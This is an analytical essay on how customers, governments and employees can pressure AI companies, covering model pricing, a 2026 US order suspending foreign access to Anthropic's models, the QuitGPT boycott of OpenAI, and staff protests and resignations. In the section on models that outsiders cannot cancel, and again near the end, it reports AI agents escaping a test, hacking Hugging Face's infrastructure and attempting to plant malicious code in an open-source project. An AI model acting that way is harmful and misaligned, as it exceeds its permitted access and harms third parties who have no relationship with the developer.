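Lower prices give users a reason to switch models. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents. A firm that ran 1,000 such tasks a month would save about $9,000 a month by moving from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2. If it had to spend $50,000 on rewriting software, retesting and retraining staff, it would recover the money in five and a half months. But the comparison leaves out every task that GLM-5.2 failed, and a single bad failure could cost a firm more than it had saved.

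Customers seem to be getting concessions. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. In September, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and needless refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the company cut the price of both models by a fifth in November, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's costs may also have fallen, and it was about to sell shares to the public, but a company with no competitors would have had less reason to pass on any savings.

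### Who can withdraw access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give foreigners access to either product. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported the order, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed it the same day. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,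 so the company cut off access for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

Most customers could manage in the meantime, since Anthropic's older models still worked and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on sale. But on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners at the same government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026) and promised a public release within weeks. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it also objected to such a process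 becoming "the long-term default". For a few days, most of the world could not use the newest models from either of the two leading developers.

Having several suppliers gives a firm almost no protection if a single government decides whether they can all serve it. Suppose a firm can choose among three suppliers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the three decide independently, the chance of losing all of them is about one in 8,000. If one government decides for all three, the chance is one in 20, the same as with one supplier.

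A downloaded open-weight model gives protection because, as AISI points out, the provider cannot change it or take it away. The June order would hardly have affected a firm that already ran a Chinese model on its own machines. But the copy slowly goes out of date, and its owner depends on somebody publishing a better one. Developers can stop publishing weights. Meta published those of its Llama 2 models in 2023, but Epoch AI's data list its Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through a hosted service. Governments could also interfere. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

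### Models that outsiders cannot cancel

By November, organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's restricted tier, while anyone could use Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. An organization approved by one company can switch to the other only if the other approves it too.

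Some models have no outside users. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on a model that Anthropic's staff used "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, running agents and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains.

Such models may become more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate within both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Neither company announced such a policy in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

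Customers do not subscribe to internal models, so if Anthropic used Model 2 in a way the public disliked, they could only cancel a public model such as Fable. That would hurt the company as long as sales of public models pay for training the private ones. But customers would be giving up a product they like to protest about one they have never seen, and they could not check whether the protest had worked. They would have even less influence if the company found other ways to earn money from its internal models. Mills mentions one such proposal, in which companies would keep the best models to themselves and sell products for science, mathematics and business that draw on them.

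A model can also harm people who have never used it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test that year and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Cancelling any OpenAI subscriptions it had would not have made Hugging Face harder for the agents to attack. The same report mentions 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. Like the rejected job applicant in the earlier example, the people who rely on that project have no relationship with the AI developer to end.

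### The argument over restricting access

The safety case starts from the risk that a few users could misuse the strongest models. Mythos took only 31 minutes to write code that exploits a known security flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI stresses that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Its testers found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered them.

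If open-weight models are six or seven months behind the best closed models, restriction also gives defenders with early access to the closed models about that long to repair their systems. Once open-weight models catch up, attackers can use them too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each.

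The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that cyber abilities can no longer be kept from attackers because open-weight models have closed the gap. Restriction can only delay attackers, but defenders can fix a lot in half a year.

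A particular restriction may not achieve much. The June order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find some software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept a useful tool from many people without stopping attackers from finding those flaws. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government was worried about more than that one report. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

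In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and on what. One example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it.

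That policy was worse for exit than a price rise. Customers cannot leave or complain over a decline they do not notice, and the policy targeted the people trying to build an alternative. Voice worked in this case only because somebody found out about the policy.

Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Universities cannot afford the billions of dollars it costs to train a new frontier model, so Konwinski proposes a research commons with a great deal of computing power, funded by public and charitable money, but concedes it would not match the budgets of the largest companies.

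A commons would give researchers somewhere else to go and the companies better-informed critics. It would help ordinary customers only if it also released competitive models, and if it published their weights, AISI's point about irreversible release would apply to them too. Konwinski's argument is more convincing about who should decide on restrictions than about whether to have any. Even Anthropic partly agrees, saying in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law would make arbitrary withdrawal harder but would not create new suppliers.

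Exit can work against safety. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more programming requests that are harmless. It had already begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, at what it called a real cost with customers. Programmers irritated by these measures can switch to a model with fewer safeguards, and the threat of losing them pushes a developer to relax its own. That would benefit paying customers, but most of the people the safeguards protect are not customers.

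### Who can still leave

People who use AI for letters, research summaries or routine programming have plenty of alternatives. Mozilla concludes that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Some users don't even need a cloud company, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year. These users have a high exit value, but losing any one of them would have little effect on a developer.

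Firms that want an AI agent to work through longer projects have two or three suppliers to choose from. They can use the competition between suppliers to negotiate price and service, and a developer has reason to listen to a customer with a large contract. But these firms are exposed if one government restricts all the suppliers at once. A firm can reduce that risk by keeping an open-weight model tested and ready, even if it rarely uses it.

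A security team that needs Mythos itself is in a weaker position. An open-weight substitute is half a year behind, and attackers may exploit a flaw within days. The team also needs the developer's approval, which may make it reluctant to complain.

Users outside the United States have to weigh who controls each option as well as how good it is. A hospital in France can rent a leading American model that the US government might cut off, or run a weaker open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one, on its own machines. Multinational companies have a similar problem with their own staff. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

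Researchers who want to study the most capable models may have to join one of the companies that own them, because no open-weight model can substitute for a system whose behaviour nobody outside the company has seen. Joining also gives them the option of resigning, which outsiders don't have.

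## Judging whether a customer boycott worked

People who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks can easily switch to another chatbot. In February and March 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged them to do so in protest. OpenAI announced a contract that many protesters hated, then agreed to change it within three days. Whether customers disciplined OpenAI depends on how many left, whether they stayed away, and whether OpenAI would have changed the contract without them.

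### From the Pentagon deal to the amended contract

QuitGPT began before the contract existed. Its organizers objected to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump, and to the US immigration agency ICE's use of a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen résumés. At that stage the campaign claimed just over 17,000 pledges to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

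On Friday 27 February the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that a Reddit post titled "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" drew 30,000 upvotes. On Saturday Anthropic's Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

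On Monday 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the contract would include stricter limits on surveillance. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters the next day, too late to have prompted the announcement.

### What the early numbers measured

The most widely quoted figure came from the market-research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday, to almost four times Friday's number. Lee did not give the number for either day, so the rise could have been from 10,000 to 39,500 or from 100,000 to 395,000.

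Lee also gave a usual figure of 9 per cent, which is the average daily change in uninstalls over 30 days. The 295 per cent is also a change from one day to the next. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DoD deal* (2026) treated 9 per cent as the normal uninstall rate and reported that the rate "now sits at 295 per cent", which is impossible because an app cannot lose more than 100 per cent of its users. The 9 per cent average does not show that uninstalls were growing. If uninstalls rise by 50 per cent one day and fall by a third the next, they return to their original level, but the average daily change is about 8 per cent.

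Daily use is better evidence of departure than uninstalls, because people often delete apps they had already stopped using. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but Lee put them only 2 per cent below the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline. Visits to the website fell by 17 per cent, although Lee's dates compare a Sunday with a Monday. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose by 3 per cent on the Monday after the deal.

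Claude ranked first only in Apple's store. In Google's store that Monday, ChatGPT was second and Claude was fifth, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's, and someone who downloaded Claude might have kept ChatGPT.

QuitGPT's own total of 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its 900 million weekly users.

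Paying customers matter more to OpenAI, and there were far fewer of them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports just over 50 million consumer subscribers on the day of the deal. If all 2.5 million had been subscribers paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost 5 per cent of its consumer subscribers and $50 million a month. Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that by June the campaign was claiming 700,000 pledges to cancel, which would be worth at most $14 million a month. OpenAI's revenue was then about $2 billion a month, so the losses would be at most 2.5 per cent and 0.7 per cent of revenue, respectively.

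### Whether the losses lasted

On 31 March, a month after the deal, OpenAI (2026) again reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. Those figures are so round that the company could have lost or gained a few million people without changing either. By December, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the new total includes business subscriptions and the February one did not. Adding the 9 million business users that OpenAI reported in February gives a fairer starting point of about 59 million, and paid use still grew by more than two-thirds from there.

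ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, Sensor Tower found that uninstalls were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April. But ChatGPT had 78 per cent more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were up by only about 30 per cent. If year-on-year user growth in March was between January's 168 per cent and April's 78 per cent, uninstalls per user that month were roughly two to three times the previous year's. The surge therefore lasted for weeks, but had largely faded by April.

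ChatGPT was already losing ground to rivals before the boycott. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which estimates app use, put its share of US daily chatbot users at 57 per cent in August 2025. The May edition put it at 45.3 per cent in January and 38.1 per cent in April. If the two editions count in the same way, ChatGPT lost about 2.3 percentage points a month before January and 2.4 afterwards, which makes it hard to see a lasting effect of the boycott.

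The main rival gaining share changed from Google's Gemini to Claude. Gemini had roughly doubled its share by February and then stayed near 25 per cent, while Claude rose from 1.5 per cent in January to 13.1 per cent in April. Apptopia attributes Claude's rise largely to a better product and to campaigns to get people to install the app. Claude had already been climbing for weeks, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that mocked ChatGPT for introducing advertising. But its US downloads jumped by 37 per cent on the Friday of the dispute and by another 51 per cent on the Saturday, which product improvements alone cannot explain. The most likely explanation is that the dispute led people to try Claude and many stayed because they liked the product. Some did not stay long. The September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) shows Claude's share reaching 16.6 per cent in July and falling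 to 14.4 per cent in August.

OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) attributes this to Anthropic gaining ground in coding and among businesses. Subscribers were also leaving, but nobody has published how many left over the Pentagon.

### Why OpenAI changed the contract

The boycott cannot have cost OpenAI much by Monday 2 March, because someone who cancels a monthly subscription has usually already paid for the rest of the month. But companies also respond to losses they expect, and OpenAI could see cancellations as they came in.

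Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people familiar with the pact, reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to the changes after a widespread backlash, and that Altman had approached a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to rework the contract. This is good evidence that the backlash as a whole mattered, but it does not show how much of the effect came from customers who left, critics who complained, or OpenAI's own staff, some of whom had publicly questioned the deal. Altman first announced the amendment in a message to employees, and The Decoder credits both the staff and the cancelled accounts with getting the company's attention.

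The original contract also had a gap. It restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to analyse location records and browsing histories bought from data brokers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it became clear over the weekend that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported. OpenAI could learn about the gap from people who had read the published clauses and explained what was missing, but not from cancelled subscriptions. The amendment dealt explicitly with purchased data, so voice probably determined what OpenAI changed, while the departures may have made it act sooner.

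The change also required little sacrifice from either side. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon had no plans for mass surveillance, it gave up little by ruling it out, and OpenAI kept its contract.

Giving up the contract would have been a much larger concession. Quiroz-Gutierrez valued the deal at up to $200 million, though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) traces that sum to a one-year contract OpenAI had won the previous June. OpenAI would lose about $200 million in revenue if 833,000 subscribers paying $20 a month left for a year. QuitGPT's 700,000 pledges would come close to that only if they all came from paying customers who stayed away for the whole year. OpenAI also had reasons beyond the contract's value to want good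 relations with the government.

Customers may well have contributed to the amendment, but the public evidence does not show that it depended on them. Internal records might show this, for instance if they include executives discussing cancellations before Altman called the Pentagon.

### What the amendment changed and what it left

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions of the text. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

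The Pentagon may still use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the clause on autonomous weapons did not change. That clause forbids the system to direct such weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so its effect depends heavily on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing. It also says that running the models on its own cloud with its own safeguards rules out fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance terms use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so it is debatable whether they cover data collected incidentally. The new protection covers only Americans. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the biggest losers were "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones".

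The amendment did not address QuitGPT's original complaint, which was about political donations. QuitGPT's organizers later turned from exit to voice. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, which lists more than 50 allied groups, asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped set up. Politicians can make that promise regardless of which chatbot voters use.

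### Why it was easy to leave

QuitGPT's organizers believed that the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow and easy", according to Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology companies. Their own boycott was narrow because it named one product, and easy because Claude was a close substitute with a free version. A MediaPost columnist who joined the boycott had already tried Claude's free version, then dropped ChatGPT and signed up for Claude.

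Users could also take some of their history with them. ChatGPT lets people download their old conversations, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memory, the details a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations. These tools raise a customer's exit value, E, because the customer gives up less by leaving. Live in the Future estimates that switching takes about thirty seconds. That may be right for someone who only occasionally asks for a recipe, but downloading an archive does not by itself give another chatbot the context a user has built up over two years.

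Leaving may get harder as these products do more. OpenAI's agent Dots, which it opened to ordinary subscribers in December 2026, follows up on business matters and monitors household spending over long periods. To switch, a customer who relies on it would have to reconnect accounts and set up every continuing task again. Data portability rules that cover only old conversations would not help much with that.

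### When rivals trade dissatisfied customers

Hirschman's warning that rivals may simply trade unhappy customers applies to chatbots. In March, people left ChatGPT for Claude over surveillance. *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that in August some programmers were leaving Claude for OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese company DeepSeek, complaining that they used up their paid allowance within an hour. The article collects comments from an online forum, so it does not establish how many people moved. If a million customers left OpenAI for Anthropic over military work and a million left Anthropic for OpenAI over usage limits, both companies would end the year the same size as they began it.

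So far the exchange of customers has been very unequal, because Claude's share of users grew about ninefold between January and April. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic also puts pressure on OpenAI's military policy only while Anthropic's is different. Anthropic had refused only particular military uses, not all military work, and MediaPost noted reports within days that Anthropic's chief executive was negotiating with the Pentagon again. If the two companies accepted similar terms, moving between them would no longer express an objection to those terms. OpenAI would also have lost the customers who cared most about surveillance, including some of its best-informed critics.

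### How GPT-4o came back

OpenAI had given in to its users once before, when there was much less sign that they were leaving. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many people preferred the older model's manner, and some thought of it as a companion. They complained in large numbers, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

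No rival sold GPT-4o, so its most devoted users had little to gain by leaving. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a company can safely ignore such users, but the company in that game already knows how much they mind, whereas OpenAI seems to have misjudged how attached people were. OpenAI's decision to restore the model looks more like the correction of one of Hirschman's repairable lapses, because the complaint was specific and OpenAI could satisfy it without asking anyone else. Money may still have played a part, since OpenAI restored the model only for paying users.

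OpenAI reversed the concession in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite new protests. By then it already knew how its users felt, so it learned much less from their complaints than it had the previous August.

### Business customers leave more slowly

App data miss most of what business customers do, and businesses provided more than 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026. Dividing that revenue among 9 million business users gives about $90 a month each, compared with about $24 for each consumer subscriber. This suggests that OpenAI loses more revenue when an office leaves than when the same number of individual subscribers do. The comparison is rough, because business revenue includes payments from software developers who build on OpenAI's models.

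A company also has more to lose by leaving. Suppose it pays $30 a month for ChatGPT for each of 500 employees and, in March, has nine months left on an annual contract. If it stops using ChatGPT then, it still owes $135,000. It must also connect the new system to its documents, repeat its security checks and retrain its staff. A company that objects to something in March may therefore take no visible action until its contract is up for renewal, when its managers may care more about price.

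Developers who pay by the amount they use can move much faster. Some reach many companies' models through a single service, such as OpenRouter, and can send their next request to a different model. Axios reported that twelve models were ahead of OpenAI's on OpenRouter in the month before the Pentagon deal, so these customers were already willing to use other companies' models. Developers who switch still have to test whether their software works as well with the new model.

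Large customers have less need to boycott, because they can privately ask for better terms and mention a competitor's offer. If that works, outsiders see neither a complaint nor a departure.

### A checklist for the next boycott

The next campaign may ask customers to give up generative AI altogether. Gary Marcus, an AI critic, called for such a boycott in September 2026 because he thinks developers have no serious plan for managing the risks (Marcus 2026, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*). Participants could not move to a rival, so E becomes the value of doing without the technology. Apptopia's May figures suggest that casual users would be more willing to do without it than frequent users. Half of casual users give up AI apps in a given month, while almost none of the most frequent users do. About a quarter of those who have lapsed come back the month after. A boycott that attracted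 mainly casual users would be hard to distinguish from this normal turnover.

These questions apply to a boycott of one company or of the whole industry:

1. What did the campaign ask for, and could the company grant it alone? OpenAI could restore a model by itself, but needed the Pentagon's agreement to amend the contract.
2. How many people stopped paying? Pledges, shared posts and percentage rises with no starting number do not answer this.
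3. What was happening before? A company that was already losing two points of market share a month will probably lose two more, boycott or not.
4. Were the customers still gone after three months, and after business contracts came up for renewal?
5. Where did they go, and does the new supplier behave differently on the point in dispute?
6. Who else was pressing for the change? Look for a dated account of what executives knew when they decided, and for similar companies that faced criticism but no boycott.
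7. What did the concession cost the company, and can it take the concession back? A signed contract term is harder to withdraw than a promise on social media, but outsiders may be unable to check whether anyone is keeping to it.

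## Staying, speaking or quitting as an employee of an AI company

OpenAI could lose a million users without a visible change in its published totals, but in November 2023 it had only about 770 employees and could not have kept its models running without them. Employees also see test results and unreleased models that customers never hear about, so they can complain about specific faults. But the company they would be criticizing pays their salaries, and much of their wealth may be in its shares.

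### What an employee can do

| Option | What gives it force | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Speak inside the company | Detailed knowledge, and a manager or committee with the power to act | Little if managers welcome it, otherwise a promotion or the job |
| Speak to a regulator, an outside evaluator or the press | The company does not control the listener | Possible dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Threaten to leave together | The company cannot replace everyone at once | Time to organize, and a risk for whoever signs first |
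| Resign quietly | The company loses a skilled person | Salary, some shares and access to information |
| Resign publicly | The company loses a skilled person, and colleagues and journalists can repeat the reasons | The same, and some future employers may be wary |

An engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a safety test before a launch can tell the launch manager, then a safety committee, then a regulator. An engineer who resigns immediately loses access to the evidence and can no longer take those steps, so employees usually have a reason to speak before quitting. That reason disappears if the launch is tomorrow or if nobody inside the company can stop it.

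### What Google's staff won in 2018

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

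Belfield attributes such successes to AI specialists' shared professional culture and their scarcity. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet". In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Belfield warns that employees' power would shrink if the supply of specialists grew faster than demand, or if newcomers did not share the older researchers' values.

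Google has since taken back much of what its staff won. It joined the Pentagon's next big cloud contract in 2022. In April 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it deleted from its principles the 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The 2018 petitioners had won a decision about one contract and a promise that managers could withdraw, but no lasting say over either. Two Google employees saw this problem in 2018 and called protests against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an anonymous email, written while they were organizing against a censored search engine for China.

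### How a threat to resign defeated OpenAI's board

The most powerful threat AI employees have made so far was aimed at the people whose job was to restrain their company, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI in 2023. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explains that the directors were supposed to put safe development ahead of money and could halt the company's attempt to build artificial general intelligence.

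On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in solidarity. By Monday Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had announced a new research division for the two men to run. By mid-afternoon that day, according to Platformer, more than 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff, over 730 people, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated both men.

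Altman returned as chief executive within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and it gained two new members whom observers considered friendlier to investors.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credits this guarantee with forcing the board to give in. It gave every employee a high exit value (E), since they could continue the same work with the same colleagues under the same boss. It also solved the coordination problem that the academic journal boards faced, because the offer did not depend on how many others left. Without the guarantee, more than 700 people would have been looking for work in the same week, and the directors might have doubted that they would go.

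A safety board is the one kind of employer that might have let the staff leave anyway. Its directors could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one, so they would have depended less on the staff than an ordinary employer does. But Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, so refusing their demands would not have slowed development. The same people would have built the same systems at Microsoft, without a non-profit board overseeing them.

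The dispute may not have been about safety. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. But any later board that wanted to stop a project on safety grounds would have to consider whether the staff would take it elsewhere. Exit makes an organization do what the people who can leave want, and in this case they wanted the company to go on as before.

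### Why almost everyone signed

Many employees probably meant what they signed. Altman was popular, the board had explained almost nothing, and staff who believed in their work could see the company falling apart over a weekend.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee with $1 million of shares at that price could expect to sell some soon if Altman returned, and might end up with nothing if the company collapsed.

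Social pressure grew with every signature. A person who had not signed was one of 385 when half the staff had signed, but one of fewer than 40 at 95 per cent, and was in effect listed as not wanting Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove Altman on Friday and had signed by Monday, so a signature did not reliably show what someone had believed three days earlier.

We would learn more from the order in which people signed than from the total, because the first hundred took a risk that the last hundred did not. A secret ballot would have told us even more. I would guess from the public evidence that conviction explains the early signatures better than the late ones, and that money gave everyone a reason to sign quickly.

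The board would have lost its staff whatever their motives, but those motives matter a great deal for predicting whether employees would make the same threat on behalf of safety. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The article does not mention any threat to resign. Such a threat would have been less credible than the one in 2023, because no company like Microsoft was offering the signatories the same pay to work more slowly. Employees who want the whole industry to slow down may have to leave it, whereas those who want to go faster can easily find another employer.

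### What speaking and leaving cost

AI companies usually pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the researcher comes to own them in stages. If a company grants shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after 18 months keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. A rival may make up the difference. In 2023, for example, Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the pay of anyone at OpenAI. Universities and charities usually cannot afford to do this, so unvested shares deter researchers from leaving the industry far more than from changing employers.

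The shares also raise the cost of voice (c), because a dismissed researcher loses them too. If a complaint adds 5 percentage points to this researcher's chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $125,000 in shares alone.

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The news site Vox published the terms in May, and within days OpenAI dropped them and began releasing former employees from their promises.

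That was a better result than most resignations achieve, and OpenAI could grant it by itself while giving up little. But ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, so a former employee who can now call the company reckless may still be sued for publishing the test results that would prove it.

### The resignations of 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and published her reasons in *The New York Times*. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expected the company to abandon its promises about advertising because it needed revenue.

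Neither resignation is known to have changed company policy. Sharma's letter gave Anthropic's managers nothing specific to fix. Hitzig's objection was specific, but OpenAI would have had to give up income to address it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had more effect, mainly because of what colleagues did next. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon then left the industry altogether. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

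Two senior colleagues backed Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. A critic who leaves can seem to have a grudge, but the same claim is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who still work there. Coxon's exit thus gave others an occasion to use voice. They cannot have risked much by speaking, since Anthropic's leaders had long said similar things.

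*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that AI chief executives increased it further by calling for a slowdown. Coxon was not the only cause, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and the July letter was already public. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, partly in response to the growing concern. But OpenAI also said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

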